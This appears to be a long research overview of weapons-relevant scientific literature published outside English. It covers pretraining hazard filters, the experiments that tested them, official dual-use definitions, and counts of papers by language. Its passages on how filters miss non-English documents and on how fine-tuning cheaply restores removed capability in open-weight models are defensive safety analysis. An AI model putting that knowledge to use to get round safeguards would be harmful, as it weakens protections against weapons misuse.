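# Weapons-relevant scientific and technical literature published outside English

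## Why the language of a document matters for AI training data

Weapons-relevant literature outside English consists of journal articles, theses, patents, official records and online posts, in languages such as Chinese, Russian, Japanese and Persian, that would help someone make or use a biological, chemical or cyber weapon more than a general education would. It is a small part of the dual-use literature, which serves legitimate purposes but could also cause serious harm. Dual-use work includes vaccine research, pesticide chemistry and the study of software flaws.

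Companies that build AI language models copy text in bulk from the public web, in many languages. Some now try to remove hazardous documents before training. The public experiments on such removal used almost entirely English text or were reported without specifying the language, so it is unclear how much hazardous knowledge a model could still learn from documents in other languages.

### How a model learns, and from what

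A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. The parameters start at random values. The training program has the model predict each successive token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, then slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. For a text of T tokens, training reduces the loss, L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), which is high when the model gives the actual next tokens a low probability.

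A language model acquires facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. It predicts sentences about Mongolia better if its parameters encode that Ulaanbaatar is the capital, so after training on enough such sentences, they do. If nothing in the training text states or implies a fact, the model cannot acquire it.

A model's pretraining corpus is the text it is first trained on. Developers usually start with a web crawl, an automated copy of billions of public web pages, such as the one the non-profit Common Crawl publishes. They discard spam, duplicates and text that scores badly on a quality test, and add selected collections such as academic papers, encyclopaedias and computer code.

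Web training data is very uneven across languages. The English version of C4, an older corpus of web text, skews towards Wikipedia, patents and American news, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Its multilingual version covers 101 languages, with 2.7 trillion tokens of English and only 600,000 of Javanese. Selecting text for quality can skew the data further. The selection methods behind DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, two web corpora that recur in the experiments below, were developed and evaluated only in English, as *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) notes. Later projects built comparable classifiers for 17 and 20 languages.

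### What a hazard filter does

A hazard filter finds and removes weapons-relevant documents from a pretraining corpus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a model trained on virology papers may give better help with harmful biology, so leaving out such text may limit that capability. The report adds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

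The alternatives come after pretraining. A developer can train the finished model to refuse certain questions, or use "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase its knowledge of a subject. Both tend to leave the knowledge recoverable, which is a particular problem for open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of these models, and a short round of extra training, called fine-tuning, can restore the capability.

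A filter's recall is the share of the target documents that it catches, and its precision is the share of its catch that belongs to the target. A developer can nearly always raise recall by accepting lower precision, but this deletes a lot of harmless text. That loss matters in biology, where *BioTIER* (2026) estimates that the highest-risk knowledge makes up a tiny proportion of the whole.

### Two experiments with filtered corpora

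O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran the most detailed public test in *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from August 2025 that later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, alike except for the data. Each run used 500 billion tokens from DCLM, then 50 billion from a mix richer in science, of which half were further web pages, 23% academic papers and 7% Wikipedia. The study targeted knowledge of biology that is harmless in itself but adjacent to weapons work, and measured it with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of such "proxy" knowledge.

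Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of about 6,000 scientific terms that a language model extracted from papers already labelled as on target. Any document with two or more of these terms goes to the second stage, a small text classifier that uses the content as a whole to determine whether the document stays. In the main runs, they skipped the classifier for the 500 billion tokens of web text and deleted everything the blocklist flagged. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or roughly 35 million out of 410 million. On a labelled test set, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Its precision on the real corpus was presumably lower, since target documents are much rarer on the web than in a test set.

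The filter was crude, but it worked. On a version of WMDP-Bio without the easily guessed questions, accuracy fell from 43% to between 34% and 37%, depending on how the researchers combined the filter's stages. Random guessing would score 25%. In a harder format that hides the alternative answers, accuracy fell to about chance. Average scores on general knowledge changed by less than two percentage points, and rose in some runs. *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account from EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that led the work, concludes that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

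The result that drew the most attention was the filtered models' resistance to tampering. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the papers that the filter targets, and they still scored below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and they expect the attacker's difficulty to be finding good text to train on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) later supported the first point in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimating that someone who already has suitable data could undo the safeguard with less than $100 of computing.

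Filtering also does not stop a model from using text it receives after training. When the questions came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. A model with a search tool can therefore use a document that was not in its pretraining corpus.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran the other main experiment, reported the same month in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). It covered a wider target, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic scored every document in the corpus with a classifier, then trained one model on the full corpus and another only on documents that scored below a threshold. On the harmful-capabilities test, also drawn from WMDP, the first model's accuracy was 33.7% and the second's was 30.8%. Anthropic describes this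 as a 33% reduction because the margin over guessing shrank from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. By the same calculation, the *Deep Ignorance* filter that did best on multiple-choice questions removed half of the margin, though the tests and models differ too much for a close comparison.

In one of Anthropic's negative results, Chen and colleagues added a second filtering stage using the classifier that scored best on labelled examples, a large model working from written instructions. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful test than the unfiltered one. They suspect that the labelled examples, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web documents. A filter's score on one kind of text may thus be a poor guide to its performance on another, and a change of language is a larger shift than the one from model-written examples to web documents.

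### Finer filters, and what happens when some text slips through

Both experiments removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, so a page on farming with two sentences about disease would lose only those sentences. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in because their models, which had up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous capabilities. After token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

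The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters. Both results are encouraging for filtering in general, but both studies used filters that missed relatively little.

A document's language matters because it can affect whether a filter misses the text. Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted their labels and found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering markedly less effective. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a toy setting. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep them from learning Spanish. The benefit of filtering dropped quickly when even a few Spanish stories remained.

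Suppose, as a made-up example, that a filter for hazardous text catches 98% of the target documents in English and none in other languages, and that 5% of the target documents are in other languages. Overall recall would be 93%, only five points lower than in English, but about 7 in 100 target documents would stay in the corpus, more than three times the 2 in 100 that would remain if the filter worked equally well in every language. Nobody has published the real share of target documents that are in other languages.

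Models can also learn from very small amounts of foreign-language text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, learned basic French from fragments in English documents. They warn that much larger models might likewise learn a dangerous capability from the few samples a filter misses.

In the newest work, *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) try to compensate for imperfect filters by using some of the removed documents as negative examples. Once every 50 training steps, an update raises the model's loss on these documents instead of lowering it. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed about 20 times as much medical text to restore the lost ability as after filtering alone. The models also got worse at medical material outside the documents used for suppression. This wider effect might help against documents in languages that the filter cannot handle, but the tests used PubMed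 papers and English examination questions, so they do not show whether it would.

Several large commercial developers say they filter for hazardous content, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none gave precise details of what or how much they had removed. Other developers have not yet started such filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering for personal data and "not safe for work" content, but leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

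### Which languages the experiments covered

| Experiment | Target of removal | Language of the corpus | Basis of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Weapons-adjacent biology | English | Terms from PubMed papers; classifier trained on papers and English web text |
| Chen and colleagues | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Not stated | Classifier; languages not stated |
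| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | English | Classifier trained on academic papers and English web text |
| Shilov and colleagues | Spanish; biology | English and Spanish stories; English Wikipedia | Known labels with deliberate errors; topic classifier |
| Roland and colleagues | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, one programming language | English web text; language of the papers not stated | Sorting by source |
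| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | English | Document classifier |

An English corpus still contains stray text in other languages, as the GPT-2 case shows, but none of these projects measured how well a hazard filter recognises target documents in a language such as Russian. A blocklist matches strings of characters, so an English term will not match its Russian counterpart. A classifier might generalise better if its underlying model had learned both languages. The closest evidence comes from screening chat messages, where *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that a classifier trained only on English missed harmful requests far more often when they were translated.

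A second uncertainty, which works in the opposite direction, is that knowledge a model learns from Persian text may be of little use to someone who asks in English. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer from English to Persian in an unusually well-controlled experiment. The researchers continued training a small English model of 572 million parameters on Persian text, after deleting every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 chosen facts, and then asked the model about those facts in Persian. Most of what the model had learned in English did not carry over, and facts about Iranian subjects, which are rare in English text, hardly carried over.

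If the barrier is equally high in the other direction, unfiltered foreign documents would matter mainly for users who write in the language of those documents. This is far from certain, because the experiment tested transfer from English to Persian and used a model that was tiny by current standards. However, Oji and colleagues also cite evidence that leading models struggle with such transfer. Transfer from other languages into English matters more here, and *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) calls the transfer of facts in that direction underexplored.

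### Three separate questions

Whether a document in another language gives a model hazardous knowledge that English text would not have supplied depends on three things:

1. Is it weapons-relevant? Would it help someone make or use a weapon beyond what general education gives, a judgement that takes expertise and leaves room for dispute?
2. Is it unduplicated? That is, does it lack an English equivalent: a translation, a parallel paper by the same researchers, or an independent account with the same usable content?
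3. Does a crawl reach it, in the sense that a web-scale crawl captures its full text and not just a title or an abstract?

A document in another language adds unwelcome knowledge to the training corpus only if it meets three conditions: it is relevant, it has no English equivalent, and a crawler can reach it. These conditions are easy to confuse, for instance by treating an obscure document as a dangerous one. Suppose that the unwelcome knowledge were bread-making, and consider some documents in Japanese. A printed translation of a standard English baking manual, never put online, is relevant, but it has an English original and a crawler can't reach it. A village's handwritten register of festivals, kept in a local archive, has no English equivalent, but it isn't about bread and isn't online. A web page that translates an English encyclopaedia article about the Eiffel Tower can be crawled,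 but it has an English original and isn't about bread. A retired baker's public blog, with a method that nobody has described in English, meets all three conditions and adds bread-making knowledge that the English part of the corpus lacks.

Duplicated documents can still do harm, however. A filter that handles only English may delete an English manual and leave a Japanese translation on the web untouched. The developers of the open model *Apertus* (2025) found direct translations of test questions in training data. The second question covers only what other languages add to English, so a developer who wants to know what a filter leaves behind also has to count translations.

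In a literature of N documents, the number that meet all three conditions is N × r × u × c, where r is the share that is weapons-relevant, u is the share of those that have no English equivalent, and c is the share of documents meeting both conditions that a crawl captures. Available measurements mostly describe scientific literature as a whole, and using them for u and c assumes that weapons-relevant documents resemble the rest, which they may not. If translators have favoured militarily interesting work, u is lower than the general figure, and if institutions have kept such work offline, c is lower too.

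## What makes a document weapons-relevant

Documents help a would-be weapon-maker to very different degrees, so the share that counts as weapons-relevant depends on where one draws the line. For a reader with an ordinary general education, a document's relevance is the difference it makes:

relevance = P(success | education and document) − P(success | education alone)

"Success" here means making or using a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Nobody can run the experiment that would measure this, but the formula does set the baseline as general education rather than everything else on the web. A manual with twenty copies online is therefore as relevant as a manual with none. Whether copies exist is part of the separate question of English equivalents.

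A document's relevance also depends on who reads it. A specialist may gain a lot from a paper that a novice cannot follow, but nothing from a primer that would help the novice. In an article on AI and biology for the legal site Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) treat helping novices and extending what experts can do as separate threats.

The severity of the possible harm also matters. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) devised a procedure for deciding which findings their employer, the research organisation RAND, should publish. Reviewers score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, and the two scores together place the finding in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Most findings can be published unchanged, some are published without their methods or data,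 and in rare cases the project stops.

### Sensitive, secret, controlled and "about weapons"

A document is weapons-relevant if it would help someone build a weapon. This is different from being sensitive (its release would hurt someone, as with patient records), secret (its owner restricts access, as an army may do with its payroll) or controlled (the law requires a permit to share it). A document's subject doesn't determine its relevance either. A routine laboratory paper that never mentions weapons may help someone build one, while a history of a weapons programme may cover the directors, the budgets and the diplomatic fallout without helping anyone build anything.

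Automated classifiers can flag text for its subject even when it would be of no use to a weapons programme. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier to detect worrying conversations about nuclear technology. In a test on several hundred invented conversations, it caught 94.8% of the worrying ones and raised no false alarms. In real use, however, it flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviewed flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. A hazard filter that scores each document alone lacks this second check and could remove a lot of journalism and history.

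Legal control is also a poor guide, because publishing a document can lift the restrictions on it without changing its usefulness to a weapon-maker. Australia's list of defence and dual-use goods covers publishing as well as export, according to Griffith University's *DSGL Self Assessment Search Guide*. But the University of Queensland's *DSGL Exemptions* describes an exemption for technology already in the public domain, so an author may need a permit to publish a text that anyone can then share freely. Much of what a crawler copies from the open web would qualify for this exemption, so developers could not simply use control lists to label a pretraining corpus.

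### How the official definitions differ

US policy has changed recently. The 2024 policy, which Atanda and colleagues quote, defined dual-use research "of concern" as work whose results someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification" to pose a significant threat. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) found that American biosafety staff considered key terms in that policy undefined or inconsistent.

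The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced it in July 2026. The new policy bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. The ban covers a project if it aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as a more harmful agent, and is capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". These can include harm from the knowledge itself, known as an information hazard. Projects that only might produce one of the seven outcomes go to independent reviewers. A project falls into this weaker category only if specialists see a non-trivial likelihood of the outcome, so one that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. Officials describe the change as a move from using lists to assessing risk.

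The US policy governs funding far more than publication. It lets journals decide whether to review manuscripts more strictly, and ASPR, the federal preparedness office, states that the government does not intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

China uses both risk grades and lists. Article 36 of the *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020, English text hosted by China Daily) sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk by its potential harm to health, industry, agriculture and the environment. Only organisations established in China may do high- or medium-risk work, and they must first get approval or register. Article 62 adds official lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technology usable for bioterrorism or weapons. Legislators amended the law in April 2024 (NPC Observer, *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*),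 so details may differ from the 2020 text.

The Chinese law also has a wider purpose. Asia CHS's *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in China* (2026) compares the law's definition of biosecurity with the OECD's. The OECD's definition covers the loss, theft, misuse or release of pathogens and toxins. The Chinese definition also covers ecosystems, the healthy development of biotechnology and national security in general.

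Export controls rely mainly on lists. The Australia Group, through which governments coordinate their controls on chemical and biological goods, publishes common lists of materials, equipment, technology and software. "Technology" can include written technical information, so a scientific paper can need an export permit.

The newest proposals would control data by tier. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, are mainly worried about AI models trained on biological data such as gene sequences. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. The vast majority of biological data would fall under Level 0, which has no restrictions. Levels 1 to 4 cover virus data of increasing concern, from general patterns to data on variants more dangerous than the natural ones, with tighter access at each level. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) made the case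 for data controls in the journal *Science*, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI tools rather than data.

Some evidence supports the tiers, as two biological models whose developers left out certain virus data did noticeably worse on virus tasks. However, the ranking assumes that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially useful for training dangerous models. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the scheme would need revision if this worked in general. Jassi Pannu, a co-author, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that no expert-backed guidance yet exists on which data pose meaningful risks.

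| Scheme | What it classifies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US policy of 2026 | Research projects | Seven outcomes and their possible consequences; foreign partners |
| China's Biosecurity Law | Research activities; organisms, toxins, equipment and technology | Three grades of risk; official lists |
| Export controls | Goods, software and technology | Lists, with exemptions |
| Bloomfield and colleagues | New pathogen data | Five tiers |
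| Atanda and colleagues | Findings before release | Probability and impact of misuse |

Only the RAND procedure comes close to grading a text by what a reader could do with it. The others grade experiments, goods or datasets, so one has to infer a document's status from them.

### One document, several classifications

The best-known disagreement concerns an influenza study by a Dutch team. In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended against publishing it in full. The Dutch government instead treated the manuscript as an export. According to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the lead researcher applied for an export permit under protest and received it in April 2012, and his university sued.

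The case depended on EU exemptions for basic scientific research, material in the public domain and information needed for patent applications. The university argued that the study was basic research and its methods were well known. The court ruled that the experiment had "a practical goal" and so went beyond basic research. An appeal court annulled that ruling on procedural grounds in July 2015, and Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) asks whether this returned the debate to its starting point. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, finds the scope of the basic-research exemption contentious in Europe and the United States.

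The schemes would also disagree about other documents, such as a dataset on inherited deafness in Chinese families. Under Articles 53 to 57 of the Biosecurity Law, China claims sovereignty over the country's human genetic resources, and anyone giving information about them to a foreign organisation must first report to the science ministry and submit a copy. In the scheme of Bloomfield and colleagues, the dataset is at level 0 because the higher levels cover only viruses. China has good reasons for its rule, but they have little to do with weapons.

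The US policy has a comparable category. It bars federal money for any life-science research that involves a foreign country, institution or person "of concern", so even a study of crop yields could be ineligible. Using the category to label documents would overstate the hazard in the listed countries' scientific literature simply because of where the authors work.

The US policy does not prohibit purely computational studies unless a party of concern takes part, even if they design new forms of a biological agent. The data behind such a study could still belong in one of the upper tiers.

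### Four ordinary documents

An outbreak report describes who fell ill, where, and how the authorities responded. It is often alarming but usually of little use for a weapon, because it describes events rather than methods. If it includes virus sequences or links variants to their rate of spread, Bloomfield and colleagues would put that data in a restricted tier. They would lift the restriction during a serious outbreak because the data, though just as relevant to weapons, could then save lives if shared quickly, and that benefit would outweigh the risk.

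**A vaccine-production thesis** has a good purpose, and the US policy leaves room for developing medical products. But a thesis tends to be long and practical, and practical experience of handling a microbe can also be used for bad purposes, to a degree that depends heavily on the microbe. Official status and relevance are most likely to diverge in this case, because a thesis can be quite relevant without involving any of the seven outcomes.

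The biological policies mostly do not apply to a pesticide patent, but chemical export lists may. A patent must disclose its invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and the EU exempts the information needed for a patent application from its export controls. Most pesticide patents concern compounds that would not interest a weapon-maker. A few involve chemistry closer to what the control lists cover, and patent offices publish those too.

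A software vulnerability notice tells users that a product has a flaw and needs an update. A short warning is of little use to an attacker, but a full demonstration of the flaw is much more useful. The notice becomes less relevant as users install the update. Biological and chemical documents have no close parallel to this, because a method in an old thesis does not stop working when other people have read it.

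### Why tests use harmless stand-ins

A public test of weapons knowledge would have to include the answers, which would make the test a weapons-relevant document. Benchmark builders therefore ask about facts closely related to the dangerous ones. They assume that a model that can answer these questions is more likely to be able to supply the dangerous facts than one that can't. WMDP-Bio, the test used in the main filtering experiments, covers six topics in dual-use biology this way.

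This makes research possible, but O'Brien and colleagues state that the test does not measure a model's ability to help with a weapon, which may also require interpreting images or using tools over many steps. The test also has weaknesses as a measure of factual knowledge, because always picking the longest answer on the full test scores 46%, far above chance.

A filter built from papers on neighbouring topics selects documents by topic. It may delete an outbreak report because the vocabulary matches, yet keep a production thesis that discusses equipment and yields. The topics also reflect what the benchmark's developers had in mind, so they might not include a method that only Japanese or Russian researchers have discussed.

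A better standard may be possible despite secrecy. For the nuclear classifier, government specialists gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, classified at a level they could share. They then checked the classifier's scores against the labels they expected. A similar arrangement for biology or chemistry could bring the proxy closer to actual weapons relevance, but outside researchers would find the results harder to check.

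### Does hands-on skill matter more than text?

An old objection is that people do not build difficult things from documents alone. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found none that had succeeded using only published descriptions; those that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one. The descriptions lacked tacit knowledge, which is skill that its owners have never written down and may not know they have.

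Applied to weapons, the argument is that a novice would still fail in the lab with every relevant document, and an expert would not need most of them. In the formula above, the novice's chance of success would be close to zero with or without the document. Removing documents from a pretraining corpus would then do little good.

A language model can do more than a library. It can take a description of a failed attempt, suggest a cause, and answer the next question, as a colleague might. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 statement that it "could not rule out" significant help from Claude Opus 4 to people with basic scientific training who sought such weapons. They also cite OpenAI's decision that year to treat its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. These judgements about safety margins do not establish that a model lets a novice succeed where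 a library would not, but both concern models that are now well behind the best.

Much depends on whether the missing skill is unwritten or only scattered. Some of it is manual skill that a model working through text cannot supply. But people also record much of their practical experience in scattered remarks, in places few outsiders read. A model trained on thousands of these remarks might assemble something like a colleague's advice. If so, the coaching argument is a reason to consider documents more important, and to focus less on papers with frightening titles and more on plain accounts of what went wrong and how someone fixed it.

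The coaching argument is somewhat stronger when the person can't read the document's language. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model with a search tool may add little when the person could have run the same search. That is less true of a page in Persian for someone who reads only English, because the model also finds the passage, translates it and explains it.

### Does weaker oversight mean more hazardous literature?

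One reason to expect more weapons-relevant material in languages other than English is that some countries supervise dual-use research less closely. This reasoning holds only if oversight is weaker where people publish in other languages, weaker oversight leads to more hazardous papers, and those papers appear in the local language.

The first premise is partly true, but it doesn't help the argument. Oversight of dual-use research is weak almost everywhere, and English-speaking countries are no exception. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* reports that only one of the 27 countries with laboratories at the highest level of containment had comprehensive national legislation on such oversight. GHS Index's *Bigger than COVID-19* reports that 75% of countries scored low in 2019 on a group of capacities that included this oversight.

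*Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, compared the published rules of ten G20 members with American ones. For work with any biological agent, Canada's rules matched on all ten points. China's matched on seven and partly matched on three. Britain's also matched on seven, but the auditors found nothing comparable on biosecurity programmes or keeping an inventory. Japan's matched on none, largely because its general rules cover only genetically modified organisms. On the extra precautions for high-risk work, Canada matched on seven of nine points, Australia and China on six each, and the other members on fewer.

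On paper, China's rules are closer to the American ones than Britain's are. GAO did not check whether laboratories follow the rules, and it warns against reading its comparison as a ranking. Some Chinese scholars criticize practice in their own country. Wang and Zhai (2025), in *Dual-use research assessment in emerging medical biotechnology*, report difficulties in even identifying dual-use issues. The comparison also leaves out Russia, as well as Iran, which is not in the G20. GAO left out some countries partly because of the cost of translating rules that had no official English version.

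None of these surveys tests the second premise, because they looked at rules and capacities and did not count papers. To test it, researchers could give specialists a mix of papers from before and after a country introduced oversight, with the origin hidden, and ask them to grade each one. Any effect could be small, because the rules mostly target a narrow class of experiments, and the vaccine thesis and the pesticide patent would exist under almost any rules.

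The third premise also has a weakness. The experiments that oversight is meant to catch often produce striking results, which scientists have every reason to publish in an international journal, in English, as the Dutch team did. Lax supervision could therefore add as much to the English literature as to the local one. Until someone grades comparable samples, differences in oversight are not a good reason to assume that the share of weapons-relevant documents is higher or lower in Chinese or Russian than in English.

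## Journals, theses and patents in other languages

Nobody has measured how much of any scientific literature is weapons-relevant, but one can estimate how large each literature is. English accounts for between two-thirds and nearly all of the world's journal articles, depending on the database. Much of the uncertainty comes from China, whose science journals publish more than 800,000 papers a year in Chinese, few of which appear in international databases. Article counts also leave out theses and patents, which add a great deal more text.

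### English in world science

The largest study of the question is *A smack of all neighbouring languages* (Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière, 2025), from the University of Montréal. It covers 87.6 million journal articles and conference papers from 1990 to 2023. The researchers took the publications from Dimensions, a commercial database, and the language of each from OpenAlex, a free one. They matched the two by DOI, a permanent identifier that many publishers attach to articles. The share of publications in English fell from 93.86% in 1990 to 85.51% in 2023.

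Scientists continue to publish in English, and the number of English papers rose nearly sixfold, from 877,493 to 4,989,675 a year. Papers in all other languages together rose about fifteenfold, but from a much smaller base, and only Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish individually grew faster than English. Some of the non-English growth comes from databases adding existing journals.

Almost every paper in the study's category of natural sciences and engineering, which includes chemistry and computing, was in English. The share was somewhat lower in biology and medicine, and lowest in the social sciences and humanities, at 91%. All of these figures are higher than the 2023 total of 85.5%, probably because they average over years when more of the literature was in English, or leave out non-English papers that the database could not assign to a field.

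Citations favor English even more heavily. Of 1.48 billion references in the papers studied, 98.89% were to documents in English, and the share was at least 92% even in countries that publish least in English, such as Indonesia and Brazil. Pradier and colleagues warn that the databases record reference lists far more often for English papers than for others. Still, a specialist who follows references from paper to paper will seldom reach anything in another language. A web crawler follows links between pages, so a pretraining corpus may include a paper that nobody abroad cites.

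### Why the counts disagree

Web of Science, long the standard commercial index, selects journals partly by how often other researchers cite them, which favours English. OpenAlex takes in almost any document with usable metadata, such as a title, authors and abstract. *Evaluating the linguistic coverage of OpenAlex*, by Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues, reports that among articles published from 2000 to 2020, 96.4% of those in Web of Science are in English, compared with 75% of those in OpenAlex. German and French are four times as common in OpenAlex as in Web of Science, Japanese 31 times and Korean 60 times.

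Even OpenAlex's 75% share for English is too high, because many of its language labels are wrong. Its software infers a paper's language from the abstract, or from the title if there is no abstract, and journals in other languages often supply both in English. Céspedes and colleagues drew a sample of 6,836 articles and had 14 people look for the full texts, which allowed them to confirm the language of 5,747. About 15% of OpenAlex's labels were wrong, mostly because papers in other languages were labelled as English. The researchers estimate that these include some 5.5 million papers in Chinese, 4 million in Russian and 3.6 million in Korean. After correction, the English share falls to 68%, the Chinese share roughly doubles and the Russian share nearly triples.

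In OpenAlex, China's output of supposedly English papers rises until it matches that of the United States in 2011, then drops sharply until 2016. Web of Science and Scopus, another commercial index, show steady growth over the same years. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, first suspected that the database had assigned foreign institutions to China. But when they checked the 50 largest institutions that had papers in 2011 and none in 2016, all 50 were Chinese.

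Anyone who relied on OpenAlex alone would wrongly conclude that Chinese-language science had nearly ended in 2016. The apparent drop came from the loss of records from CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure), the country's main full-text database. CNKI supplied 60% to 70% of OpenAlex's Chinese records from 2003 to 2011, but only 1.6% by 2016. OpenAlex labelled these records as English, but 99% of the CNKI papers that Zheng and colleagues sampled were in Chinese. They suspect that CNKI had tightened access for overseas users, though they could not see either organisation's systems.

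| Count | Coverage | English |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | Selected journals, 2000–2020 | 96.4% |
| Pradier and colleagues | Papers in Dimensions matched by DOI, 2023 | 85.5% |
| Digital Science | All publications in Dimensions | 82% |
| OpenAlex, as labelled | Articles, 2000–2020 | 75% |
| OpenAlex, corrected by Céspedes and colleagues | Articles, 2000–2020 | 68% |

The third row comes from *In the spotlight*, a count by Digital Science, which owns Dimensions. It covers 139.6 million publications and also relies on titles and abstracts. German comes second with 4%, then Japanese with 2.4% and French with 2.2%. Chinese is not in the top six, which reflects the database's coverage more than the amount of science published in Chinese.

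The Montréal figures have both weaknesses. They use OpenAlex's labels, and they miss papers without a DOI, which many small publishers can't afford. In Latin America, 54% of the journals in the main directory of open-access titles have no permanent identifiers. Much of Asia gets its DOIs from agencies that the big databases don't use. Pradier and colleagues therefore call their results a lower bound on the diversity of languages.

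The broad counts are the better guide to training data, since crawlers don't select papers by citation count. The corrected 68% is the best of these counts, but it is probably still too high because it omits the CNKI papers that OpenAlex stopped collecting.

### China

China's own grant records avoid some of these problems. When a grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main government funder of natural science and engineering, ends, scientists must report everything they published from it, in any language, and an incomplete list can count against them. *The anglicization of science in China*, by Li, Zheng and Ni, uses these reports to examine 2,209,987 journal and conference papers from 183,457 projects that began between 2010 and 2015. English accounted for 66.2% of the papers and Chinese for 33.8%.

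The English share varies considerably by field. It was highest in chemistry, at 83.8%, followed by mathematics and physics at 79.9%. In the health sciences it was about 60%, and more than 80% of that field's papers on traditional Chinese medicine were in Chinese. The share was lowest, at 36.3%, in management, which includes much of the social science that the foundation funds. Conference papers sometimes differ sharply from articles in the same field. For example, only 40% of chemistry conference papers were in English.

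Prestige affects the language of publication about as much as subject does. In "key" projects, the large grants for senior researchers, 79.3% of papers were in English, compared with 41.4% in projects reserved for less developed regions. Papers published in Chinese therefore come disproportionately from provincial institutions, and probably lean towards applied work. An applied paper from a provincial institute may contain more practical detail relevant to weapons than a striking result in an international journal, though nobody has compared the two.

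The share of these papers written in English also rose, from 53.4% in 2010 to 80.3% in 2020. It rose in every field, including by 41 percentage points in earth sciences.

However, these are the foundation's projects, which Li and colleagues describe as representing China's top research. Hospital doctors, factory engineers and agricultural stations publish too, often without such a grant. The best source that covers them is the yearly "blue book" on science journals from the China Association for Science and Technology. *2025年我国科技期刊达5337种，十年增幅超6%* (代, 2026), a newspaper report on the latest edition, puts the number of citable papers in China's Chinese-language journals at 842,500 in 2025, down from 970,800 in 2016. Chinese scientists also published 968,500 international papers in 2025, presumably almost all in English. On these numbers, a little under half of China's new science papers are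 in Chinese. Science ministry figures for 2020, quoted by Li and colleagues, show nearly the same split, with 452,000 papers in domestic journals and 553,000 in international ones.

The real number of Chinese-language papers may be higher than 842,500. Dividing that figure by the average of 227 papers per journal, which 代 also reports, gives about 3,700 journals. China has 5,337 science journals, 556 of them in English, so around a thousand seem to be missing from the count. *影响力稳步提升 我国科技期刊总量达5325种* (温, 2025) reports that the previous year's edition put the output of all Chinese science journals from 2015 to 2024 at more than 12 million papers, an average of over 1.2 million a year.

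International databases leave out many papers in other languages, as a comparison with the Montréal study shows. Its figures imply about 846,000 papers in 2023 in all languages other than English, roughly as many as China's Chinese-language journals alone publish in a year. If Dimensions contained none of the Chinese papers, adding 842,500 of them to its 2023 total would lower the English share from 85.5% to about 75%. This rough calculation mixes two years and two definitions of a paper, but an error of about 10 percentage points would matter more than most of the trends the study reports.

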